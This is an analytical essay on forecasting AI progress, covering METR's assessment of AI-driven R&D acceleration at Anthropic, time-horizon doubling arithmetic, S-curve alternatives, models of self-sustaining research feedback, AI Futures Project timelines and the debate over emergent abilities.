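The model is the same for all of these lines. The release date has a similar effect. If Anthropic had announced the same model one month later, it would have been 4.7 points above the line instead of 5.8, and the ratio for the shortest segment would have fallen from 3.6 to 2.4. Companies move announcements by a month for many reasons unrelated to the pace of research.

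Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 is more informative. It gives 0.43 years, which means Mythos Preview arrived about five months ahead of the old trend. This figure doesn't depend on a breakpoint, and it isn't a forecast. The lead could be the beginning of faster growth, or it could stay the same in later models.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considers several ordinary explanations for the apparent acceleration. One data point could be a fluke and should barely move anyone's estimate of the trend. Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI and may have caught up. It may also have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. A company can't multiply its spending by five every few months, so it can bring progress forward this way only once.

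Todd also predicted that if the jump on the index reflected general ability, METR would find a time horizon of around six hours at 80% success. METR measured about four hours, which is a little over half a doubling short, or roughly two months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's intervals for models this strong are wide, so the shortfall doesn't refute the index, but it suggests that five months may be too generous.

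Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upwards but denied that AI assistance had doubled its pace of progress. It attributed the gains to its human researchers but declined to give details, so outsiders can't check this explanation. It also cited an informal poll in which employees estimated that they were about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thought they would need to be about forty times as productive to double the company's rate of progress.

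The timing supports Anthropic's position, at least for this model. Mythos Preview could not have helped much with the research that produced it, and any AI help researchers got came mostly from earlier, weaker models.

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored 1 point above the old trend line, well within the normal scatter. This fits the idea that Mythos Preview was ahead mainly because it was bigger. But Opus 4.7 is weak evidence against an acceleration, because it belongs to a smaller class of model and came out too soon for Mythos to have contributed much to it. Anthropic also left it out of the slope calculation because it did not advance the frontier. That rule is correct for a frontier curve, but it means the fit excludes any model that lands on the trend shortly after a very strong one.

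### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By autumn there were more models, and METR had examined them much more closely. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published on 5 November, reports the results of an investigation inside Anthropic that ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post summarising the assessment, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

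Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. METR, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

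The unreleased models affected the estimate most. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With these included, METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's system card for another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7. METR attributes the difference to the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

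Anthropic gained as much on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which accounts for scatter in the scores under one method of analysis but not for the possibility that the method was wrong.

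Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analytical choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. An estimate of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain. METR evidently doesn't consider all of these choices equally good, but a reader who sees only the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would think the lower values had been ruled out.

The figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have understated its earlier results, in which case its own series overstates recent growth and the combined series is more accurate. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case including them hides part of a real acceleration.

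Todd's point about catching up applies here too. Suppose a developer starts the year six points behind the frontier and draws level by the end, while the frontier rises 14 points. The developer gains 20 points. If it had previously been gaining 14 a year, its slope ratio is about 1.4, even though the frontier's pace hasn't changed. A single company's curve is a good guide to how that company is doing, but a forecast of when any AI system will first have some ability should use the curve for all developers. On Epoch's index, that curve was still close to its old slope in September. But Epoch can only score models it can test, and Anthropic's strongest models were internal.

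METR gave several reasons its estimate could be wrong. It may be too high because the index covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Chan and Huamani report this caveat in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, along with the possibility that Anthropic had understated its earlier progress. Infobae adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

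The caveat about messy work seems the most serious for anyone forecasting new abilities. METR's later tests found models weaker at work that calls for judgement, and those abilities could keep improving at much the same rate even if the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks doubled.

Infobae reports that the estimate could also prove too low if AI automates more of the research and progress speeds up again. This concerns the coming months and doesn't change the measurement for the past year.

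### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

Mythos Preview may have been a single jump, after which Anthropic's models kept improving at the old rate from a higher starting point, or the rate of improvement may have increased and stayed higher. A single jump would make every later forecast date about five months earlier. If the rate doubled, the gap between the old and new forecasts would keep growing.

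A single jump can also produce a slope ratio well above 1. Using the figures from the Opus 4.7 card, suppose that Anthropic's models stayed on the old line from October 2025 until April 2026, rose 5.8 points above it, and then kept that lead until October 2026. Comparing only the end points gives a ratio of 1.4. If the models are evenly spaced, fitting a second line that starts from the old one in October 2025 gives about 1.5. So the lower end of METR's interval is about what one jump would produce with no lasting change of pace.

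METR's central estimate is harder to explain by the jump alone, because the lead would then have stopped growing in April. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate for a year would put the last model about 12 points above the old line, twice the lead of Mythos Preview, so the later models would have had to add as much again.

thezvi makes the same argument from the chart of scores. Looking only at public models, he thinks one could defend the view that there was a step at Mythos and no other change in the rate. He was always sceptical of that view, and in his opinion the points for the internal models rule it out. He is probably right that they make it much less likely. But the conclusion now depends on three models that only Anthropic can run, scored partly on benchmarks that only Anthropic has. They are also the newest points in the series, which are the ones that later data most often revise.

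A mixture of the two is quite plausible, and it fits METR's account of the causes best. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. The series would then have an early jump, from a larger model or a better training method for example, followed by a steeper slope as AI took over more of the work. A single ratio fitted to the whole year would average the jump and the steeper slope. It would overstate the lasting change if most of the gain came from the jump, and understate the current pace if most of the gain came in the last few months.

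More models would help settle this. If Anthropic returned to its old rate of improvement, its lead over the old trend would stay constant and the slope ratio would drift back towards 1 as the late segment got longer. If the pace had really doubled, the lead would grow by about a point a month, and after a year that growth would be very hard to mistake for noise.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

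METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Its best guess is about 80%, which Infobae describes as highly uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. If the true pace were only 1.3 times the old rate and AI accounted for just over half of the increase, AI would have raised the pace by less than a fifth. Both cases are consistent with METR's claim that AI caused most of the acceleration.

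METR is more confident about what did not cause the change. It had the internal figures to check, and it rules out faster growth in training compute. Anthropic has been increasing its training compute all along, and a steady increase helps produce the steady part of the trend. To speed up the trend, compute would have had to start growing faster than before.

The finding counts against Todd's suggestion of a one-off burst of compute, at least as an explanation for the whole year. Mythos may still have been five times larger than its predecessor. A developer that has kept its models at one size for a while can release a much larger one and still be on its long-run trend.

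Even with compute excluded, the change of pace could have causes other than AI, such as better algorithms from human researchers, better data and more staff. The evidence for AI is less direct. In a passage that thezvi quotes, METR finds that staff interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace. That is a fairly weak standard, since the same interviews might also be consistent with a smaller effect. Staff also told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does not yet make major contributions on its own.

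According to The Indian Express, employees who used the most capable internal model said in an October survey that AI made them around 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them quickly in informal polls, and one person's productivity is different from the speed of a whole company.

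It is also unclear what such a number means. When Anthropic reported its earlier figure of four, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* whether the company would really value its AI as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now. An employee who uses AI to build a tool they would otherwise never have built may sincerely report a large gain, even if the tool is worth little to the company.

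Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have grown eightfold. Kwa (2026) finds that, under standard economic assumptions about how the parts of research combine, coding agents alone more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output.

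For example, if research output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double it. The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. AI agents can easily write long-winded code, and if half of the new lines add nothing, research output would grow by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2. Kwa presents his result as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

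Even a reliable figure for researchers' productivity would have to be converted into a pace of progress, because researchers who work faster still have to wait for experiments, which need computers. Anthropic estimated that a fortyfold productivity uplift would double the pace. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that a fourfold uplift would multiply it by about 1.75. If the pace grows as a fixed power of the uplift, the reported twelvefold gain would multiply the pace by about 1.6 on Anthropic's estimate and 2.7 on Greenblatt's. METR's figure of 1.9 is between the two, but so is nearly every other figure seriously proposed, so the surveys are only weak evidence for it.

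The benchmark evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore stronger than the public evidence that AI caused the speedup. The cause matters for forecasting because gains from AI assistance could compound, with better models speeding up work on the next ones, whereas the gain from a single good idea by a human researcher would not.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Only part of METR's case is public. In exchange for access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and METR states that the redactions covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as limits on data or on computers for experiments. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence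 it could and could not discuss.

thezvi takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, since METR's researchers reached their conclusions after seeing the rest. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about them. The METR team had some internal disagreements as well, according to Chan and Huamani. Someone with full access would know more than the public does and might still not be sure of the answer.

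In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the commentator Markus Brinsa objects that the public received a verdict without the evidence for it. His main example is a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private version that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

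With uncertainty this large, 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally true of the central estimate, but it suggested that Anthropic was safely below a threshold it may already have crossed. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as significant. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risks from Anthropic's July models to be low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

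Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR's assessment on the day it appeared. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though it is hard to say by how much. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that an exact account of the causes would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, increasing the risks that METR is worried about.

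This is a reasonable argument for withholding the methods that made training more efficient, but it applies less well to evidence that describes only results, such as how the estimate changes when METR leaves out one model or one internal benchmark. Competitors would learn very little from those figures, which would help readers judge whether the change of pace is real. McCandlish calls the decision a tradeoff that Anthropic is still assessing. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its speed and of where the company stands against its safety policy.

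Once Anthropic releases models as strong as Models 2 to 4, Epoch and others can do some of the checking themselves. They can score the models on public benchmarks and date each one by when Anthropic finished training it. If the AECI results are sound, these models should also lie well above Anthropic's old trend on Epoch's index, by a larger margin than Mythos Preview did. This check will come months after the training runs, and by then Anthropic will presumably be using stronger models internally.

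## From a trend to a date

Once a forecaster has settled on a slope, getting a date from it takes one line of arithmetic. If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, then

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target / present value).

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come. In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, and a working month is about 167 hours. The target is 10.4 times the present value, or 3.38 doublings away. METR's doubling time depends on the year in which the trend line starts, so there are three possible answers:

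| Trend line starts in | Doubling time | Wait for a one-month horizon | Date, counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | early 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | mid-2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | early 2027 |

Changing only the trend's starting year moves the forecast date by a year. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a paper on coding agents and the software market, reports a doubling time of 129 days for the trend since 2023, based on data downloaded in October 2026. The middle row had therefore hardly changed since January, though METR's tasks provided little evidence about growth beyond 16 hours.

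The current horizon is uncertain too, and an error of a factor of two in it moves the date by one doubling time. Requiring more reliability moves the date later. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about four hours, two doublings below its horizon at 50%. If horizons double every four months, a horizon of one working month is 13.5 months away at 50% success and 21.5 months away at 80%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam starts from a much lower figure, the 16 minutes he calculates for real research tasks at OpenAI. One working month is 9.3 doublings from there, which would take just over three years at the same pace, and longer if he is right that horizons on real work grow more slowly.

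### When the doubling time itself changes

All of this assumes a constant doubling time. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

A one-month horizon arrives after 12 months instead of 13.5, a difference too small to matter much, but a horizon of a working year (2,000 hours) arrives after 21 months instead of 28. Because all the doubling times together never exceed 40 months, the formula makes the horizon infinite in a little over three years. A real horizon can't become infinite, so the formula must fail before then, but it could fail after the horizon has passed any length a forecaster cares about.

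Waiting for more data is of limited help. After six months the constant curve predicts a horizon of 45 hours and the accelerating one 47. After a year they predict 128 and 167 hours, a gap of about 30%, which would be too small to detect given that METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 117 to 480 minutes, a factor of four. After two years the predictions are about 1,000 and 6,600 hours, and the gap would be easy to detect, but by then the forecast would be of little use.

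A slowdown is just as hard to see in advance. An S-curve looks like an exponential at first, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it started on, and at half the ceiling it is only one doubling behind.

Forecasters therefore have to choose a shape for the trend based on what they think causes progress. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay on the January 2026 figures, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Presumably developers could expand it very quickly only while that share was small.

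*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that help to improve AI, distinguishes faster-than-exponential curves that become vertical at some date from those that accelerate forever without becoming vertical. If the first doubling took four months, the second half of four months, the third a third of four months, and so on, growth would outpace any exponential, but the total time would have no limit, so the curve would never become vertical. Growth can become vertical only if the time from a better model, through the research it speeds up, to the next model shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model meant that no doubling could take less than a month, the 10% curve above would turn into an ordinary, though extremely steep, exponential after 30 months.

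### A plateau fitted to the same data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue from METR's own data that a plateau is as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

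Their fuller model multiplies two S-curves:

horizon = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t)).

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the extra ability that comes from training it to reason at length, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several S-curves with staggered midpoints grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its midpoint, and then levels off. So METR's straight line may reflect a series of separate technologies, each taking over as the previous one levelled off, in which case progress stops when no new one arrives.

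The single S-curve fits the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because Ge and colleagues measured the error in horizon length, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithm of horizon length. On their measure, a five-minute error counts the same for GPT-4, whose horizon was about five minutes, as for GPT-5, whose horizon was over two hours, so the newest few models dominate the result. Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't fair and that their two-part model has more parameters.

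Later measurements contradict the single curve. An S-curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 scored 138 minutes in August, so the ceiling would be just under four hours. METR later measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours using newer tasks. Those tasks had also raised the 2025 models' scores, but the ceiling is still only about five and a half hours after adjusting for that.

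The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026, then falls below it, and METR has published no clean horizon for a stronger model since. The limited evidence available suggests that progress has not plateaued. The frontier on Epoch's index was still rising at its usual pace in September, and in METR's November tests, some abilities were still growing exponentially. If GPT-5's horizon had doubled every 196 days, it would have reached about 7 hours in early July on the original tasks, or about 11 hours on the newer ones. Mythos Preview had passed both figures by April, so both forecasts were already too low before they were due to diverge.

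Ge and colleagues set out to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and that point still holds. They did not claim to have a reliable forecast of their own. If progress continues, one can always add a third S-curve for whatever kept it going, which makes the general idea nearly impossible to refute. But it also shifts the argument to the better question of whether another advance on the scale of reasoning is coming. Many forecasters in late 2026 thought one had already begun, with AI systems that do AI research.

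### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) starts from METR's assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and works backwards to how much AI must be helping each researcher. She set out this argument the day after METR published the assessment. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.

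She starts from the two sources of progress. Developers can train a model with more computing power, or they can find better methods that get more out of the same computing power. Multiplying the two gives what researchers call effective compute. METR found that training compute had not started growing faster, so better methods have to account for the whole speedup, which means that they must have improved by more than a factor of two. If methods used to provide a share s of progress, and overall progress is now m times as fast, then

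speedup in methods = 1 + (m − 1) / s.

To double the pace of progress, methods would have to improve 3 times as fast if they provided half of progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they provided two thirds. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the overall speedup is uncertain and AI may not explain all of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists published estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that methods improve threefold to tenfold a year. Those figures imply that methods would have to improve 2.7 to 3.4 times as fast for a doubling.

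Her next premise concerns where better methods come from. Researchers have ideas, and they need computers to test them. Cotra assumes a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which the output of new methods is proportional to labour^a × experiments^(1−a). She gives the two inputs similar importance, so a is one half. If the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to supply the whole speedup, and the uplift to labour must be the speedup in methods raised to the power 1/a. With a at one half, that means squaring it. The result is an uplift of between 4 and 9. Other weights give very different results:

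| Speedup in methods | Labour weight 1/3 | Labour weight 1/2 | Labour weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 4× | 2.8× |
| 2.5× | 16× | 6× | 4× |
| 3× | 27× | 9× | 5× |

Most of the disagreement about how much uplift is needed to double the pace of progress is about this weight. If methods provide half of progress, Anthropic's estimate that its staff would need to be forty times as productive to double the pace corresponds to a labour weight of about 0.3. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a fourfold uplift gives 1.75 times the pace corresponds to about two thirds on the same assumption.

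Cotra's last adjustment is for diminishing returns. Researchers who go faster also use up the easy improvements faster, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She thinks the necessary uplift may be about ten after several months of faster progress, though substantially more or less is plausible. With an uplift of ten, it is as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Hiring nine colleagues for every researcher would not achieve this, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

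She notes that a tenfold uplift is surprisingly close to the twelvefold one that Anthropic's staff reported, but reasonable weights give anything from about 3 to 27, so the agreement means little. The result also depends on the initial assumption of a twofold speedup. If the true speedup were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same steps with half weights would give an uplift of about 2.6.

Cotra gets a forecast by running the argument forwards. Better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones, and she writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She doesn't present this as established, and according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. The forward step also needs a premise that the backward steps do not, which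 is that each improvement in the models raises research output by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a METR researcher, tried to put a number on that premise in September 2026. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even with no further growth in staff or computing power. In their model this happens when

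(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to methods) > 1.

They estimate the return to research at 1, because research inputs have had to grow about threefold a year to keep methods improving about threefold a year. For the last term they use the Epoch index, on which making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. Nobody has measured the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Since 1 / 6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

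Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual return is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and labour is only part of research, so the true return may be well below 9%.

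At first sight METR's finding two months later seems to contradict this. It doesn't, because a loop can speed progress up a good deal without sustaining itself. At 9% a point the loop has about six tenths of the strength it needs. Each gain in capability then leads to a further gain six tenths as large, which leads to another, and so on:

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

In the economists' model, if the return stayed at 9% and staff and computing power kept growing as before, progress would eventually be 2.5 times as fast as without feedback. If labour makes up only half of research effort, the return is about 4.5% and progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. The factor of 1.7 that METR's estimates attribute to AI lies between these two figures. This calculation isn't in the paper and ignores the time the loop takes, but it shows that the pace can double while feedback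 is still too weak to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, and adds that a loop may also pass the critical strength before any acceleration is visible.

This reassurance is limited because the multiplier rises steeply near the threshold. A loop at 80% of the critical strength gives five times the pace, and one at 90% gives ten. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the return per point to be rising, and the only later evidence on this comes from Anthropic's surveys. The reported uplift tripled between April and October 2026, which would meet the 15% condition if the later models were no more than about seven index points ahead. The frontier usually gains about seven and a half points in six months. If the models improved at twice that pace, they gained fifteen points, and the return per point is only about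 7%. Epoch hasn't scored the internal models, so nobody outside Anthropic can say which pace is closer to the true one. These estimates also assume that the survey responses are accurate.

Limits on other inputs could weaken the loop later. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. If faster researchers mostly wait for experiments, more uplift adds little. The Cobb-Douglas formula understates this risk because, under it, enough labour can always make up for scarce computing power. Attempts to measure how far one can replace the other have been inconclusive.

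AI may also improve some parts of training and not others. Suppose half of the computation goes to a process that AI agents can't make more efficient. Even if they eliminated the other half, the total would only halve, and progress would speed up briefly and then stall. Some parts also have a natural limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. And AI research could become automatic using only work that computers can easily check, so forecasters can't assume that messier abilities will arrive at the same time.

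METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and, in a passage that thezvi quotes, reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months. It added that its view had changed several times as more information came in, and that it wasn't confident in the current one. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026) in July about an earlier version of their paper, called their calibration "very loose" and thought an extended and rapid acceleration remained possible.

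### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes the best-known forecasts that combine a trend with a feedback loop. Much of its work concerns a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's computer model tracks effective compute and simulates how AI assistance speeds up further progress. To get a date from the model, the group has to decide how much effective compute the milestone requires.

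*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), which uses METR's time horizons, describes how Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three working years to one. Multiplying the number of doublings still needed by the doubling time gives a simple estimate of each change's effect. From a four-hour horizon, three working years are 10.6 doublings away and one working year is 9.0. The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 16 months, and the lower requirement by another 6.

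Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly over the extent to which the horizon will grow faster than exponentially. This assumption can change the predictions enormously, and it matters more than any other in forecasts based on horizons.

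In August 2026 the group therefore added revenue and coding uplift as two more ways to set the requirement. Revenue is a rough guide to usefulness, since it reflects what customers will pay for. Todd finds that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. At those rates, a tenfold increase would take 24, 18 or 13 months.

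The group prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so its simplest version assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. That makes log₂ 19, or 4.25 doublings, which take 21 months and lead to May 2028. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters:

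- With a target of 32 instead of 20, the date moves to September 2028.
- With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it moves to November 2027.
- With a present uplift of 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, it moves to September 2027.
- With a present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR itself thought too low, it moves to May 2029.

So the uncertain target matters much less here than it did for horizons. The date depends mainly on how much AI helps today, which researchers also measure badly.

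Lifland and colleagues found that forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave quite similar dates, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three by judgement. They still disagreed widely about the date. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a one in ten chance that it would come after October 2070.

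METR's assessment changed these forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. They took METR's figures to mean that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, and calculated dates in several ways:

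| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending the levels of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| The full model, matched to a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

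The last row comes from filtering the full model's simulations, which use many different assumptions. The group kept only those in which, by November 2026, AI had multiplied the pace by 1.7. In August, the chance of its rising at least that much had been less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, so the filter keeps a small set of simulations in which progress accelerates unusually fast. When the group also required a multiplier of only 1.2 in May, the dates became later.

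The dates are now most sensitive to the assumed factor of 1.7. When a model gives an observation a chance of less than 4%, either the model or the observation may be wrong. The low end of METR's range would have surprised few people. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The group's other comparison with reality also looks less dramatic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measured progress at about 65%, later 75%, of the pace in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, while the November update has the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of that scenario.

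All the forecasters behind the November update now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below half and worries that some people are overreacting to one report. He adds that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen. Kokotajlo's forecasts illustrate this. His median for artificial general intelligence was 2027 in January 2025 and the end of 2029 by that August, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The new dates assume that no company or government deliberately slows development, so a long pause would delay the milestones without showing that the method was wrong.

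## Why an ability can appear suddenly while measured progress is smooth

A forecast can get the slope of a capability curve right and still miss an ability that goes from useless to usable between one model and the next. GPT-3's three-digit addition looked like such a case. Forecasters need to know whether these jumps happen inside the models or only in the scores. A better measure should reveal gradual progress toward the ability if only the scores jump, but there may be no earlier sign of a jump inside the models.

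### The claim of 2022 and the reply of 2023

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On the paper's graphs, performance stays near random guessing until training compute reaches a certain level, then rises well above chance. One of its dozens of cases is a test of whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute. So even experts can wrongly conclude that an ability needs a new idea when it needs more scale.

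Model families also differed in the size at which an ability appeared. On one set of arithmetic problems, performance rose sharply at 13 billion weights for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a model's chance p of getting each digit of an answer right rises smoothly with size. If the answer has L digits and only a perfect answer counts, then

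accuracy ≈ p^L.

For a five-digit answer, raising p, the chance of getting each digit right, from 50% to 90% raises the chance of a fully correct answer from 3% to 59%. Over the same range, the average number of wrong digits falls linearly from 2.5 to 0.5. The accuracy formula, p⁵, treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue, but it gives curves of about the right shape.

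They then tested the idea on the GPT-3 family. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, multiplication and addition improved steadily instead of jumping. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. This fits the formula, since a model that gets each digit right a quarter of the time produces a perfect five-digit answer about once in a thousand tries. Such a model will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

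Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One gives credit only for the exact answer, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks the right option highest. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced an "emergent" ability in networks that reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

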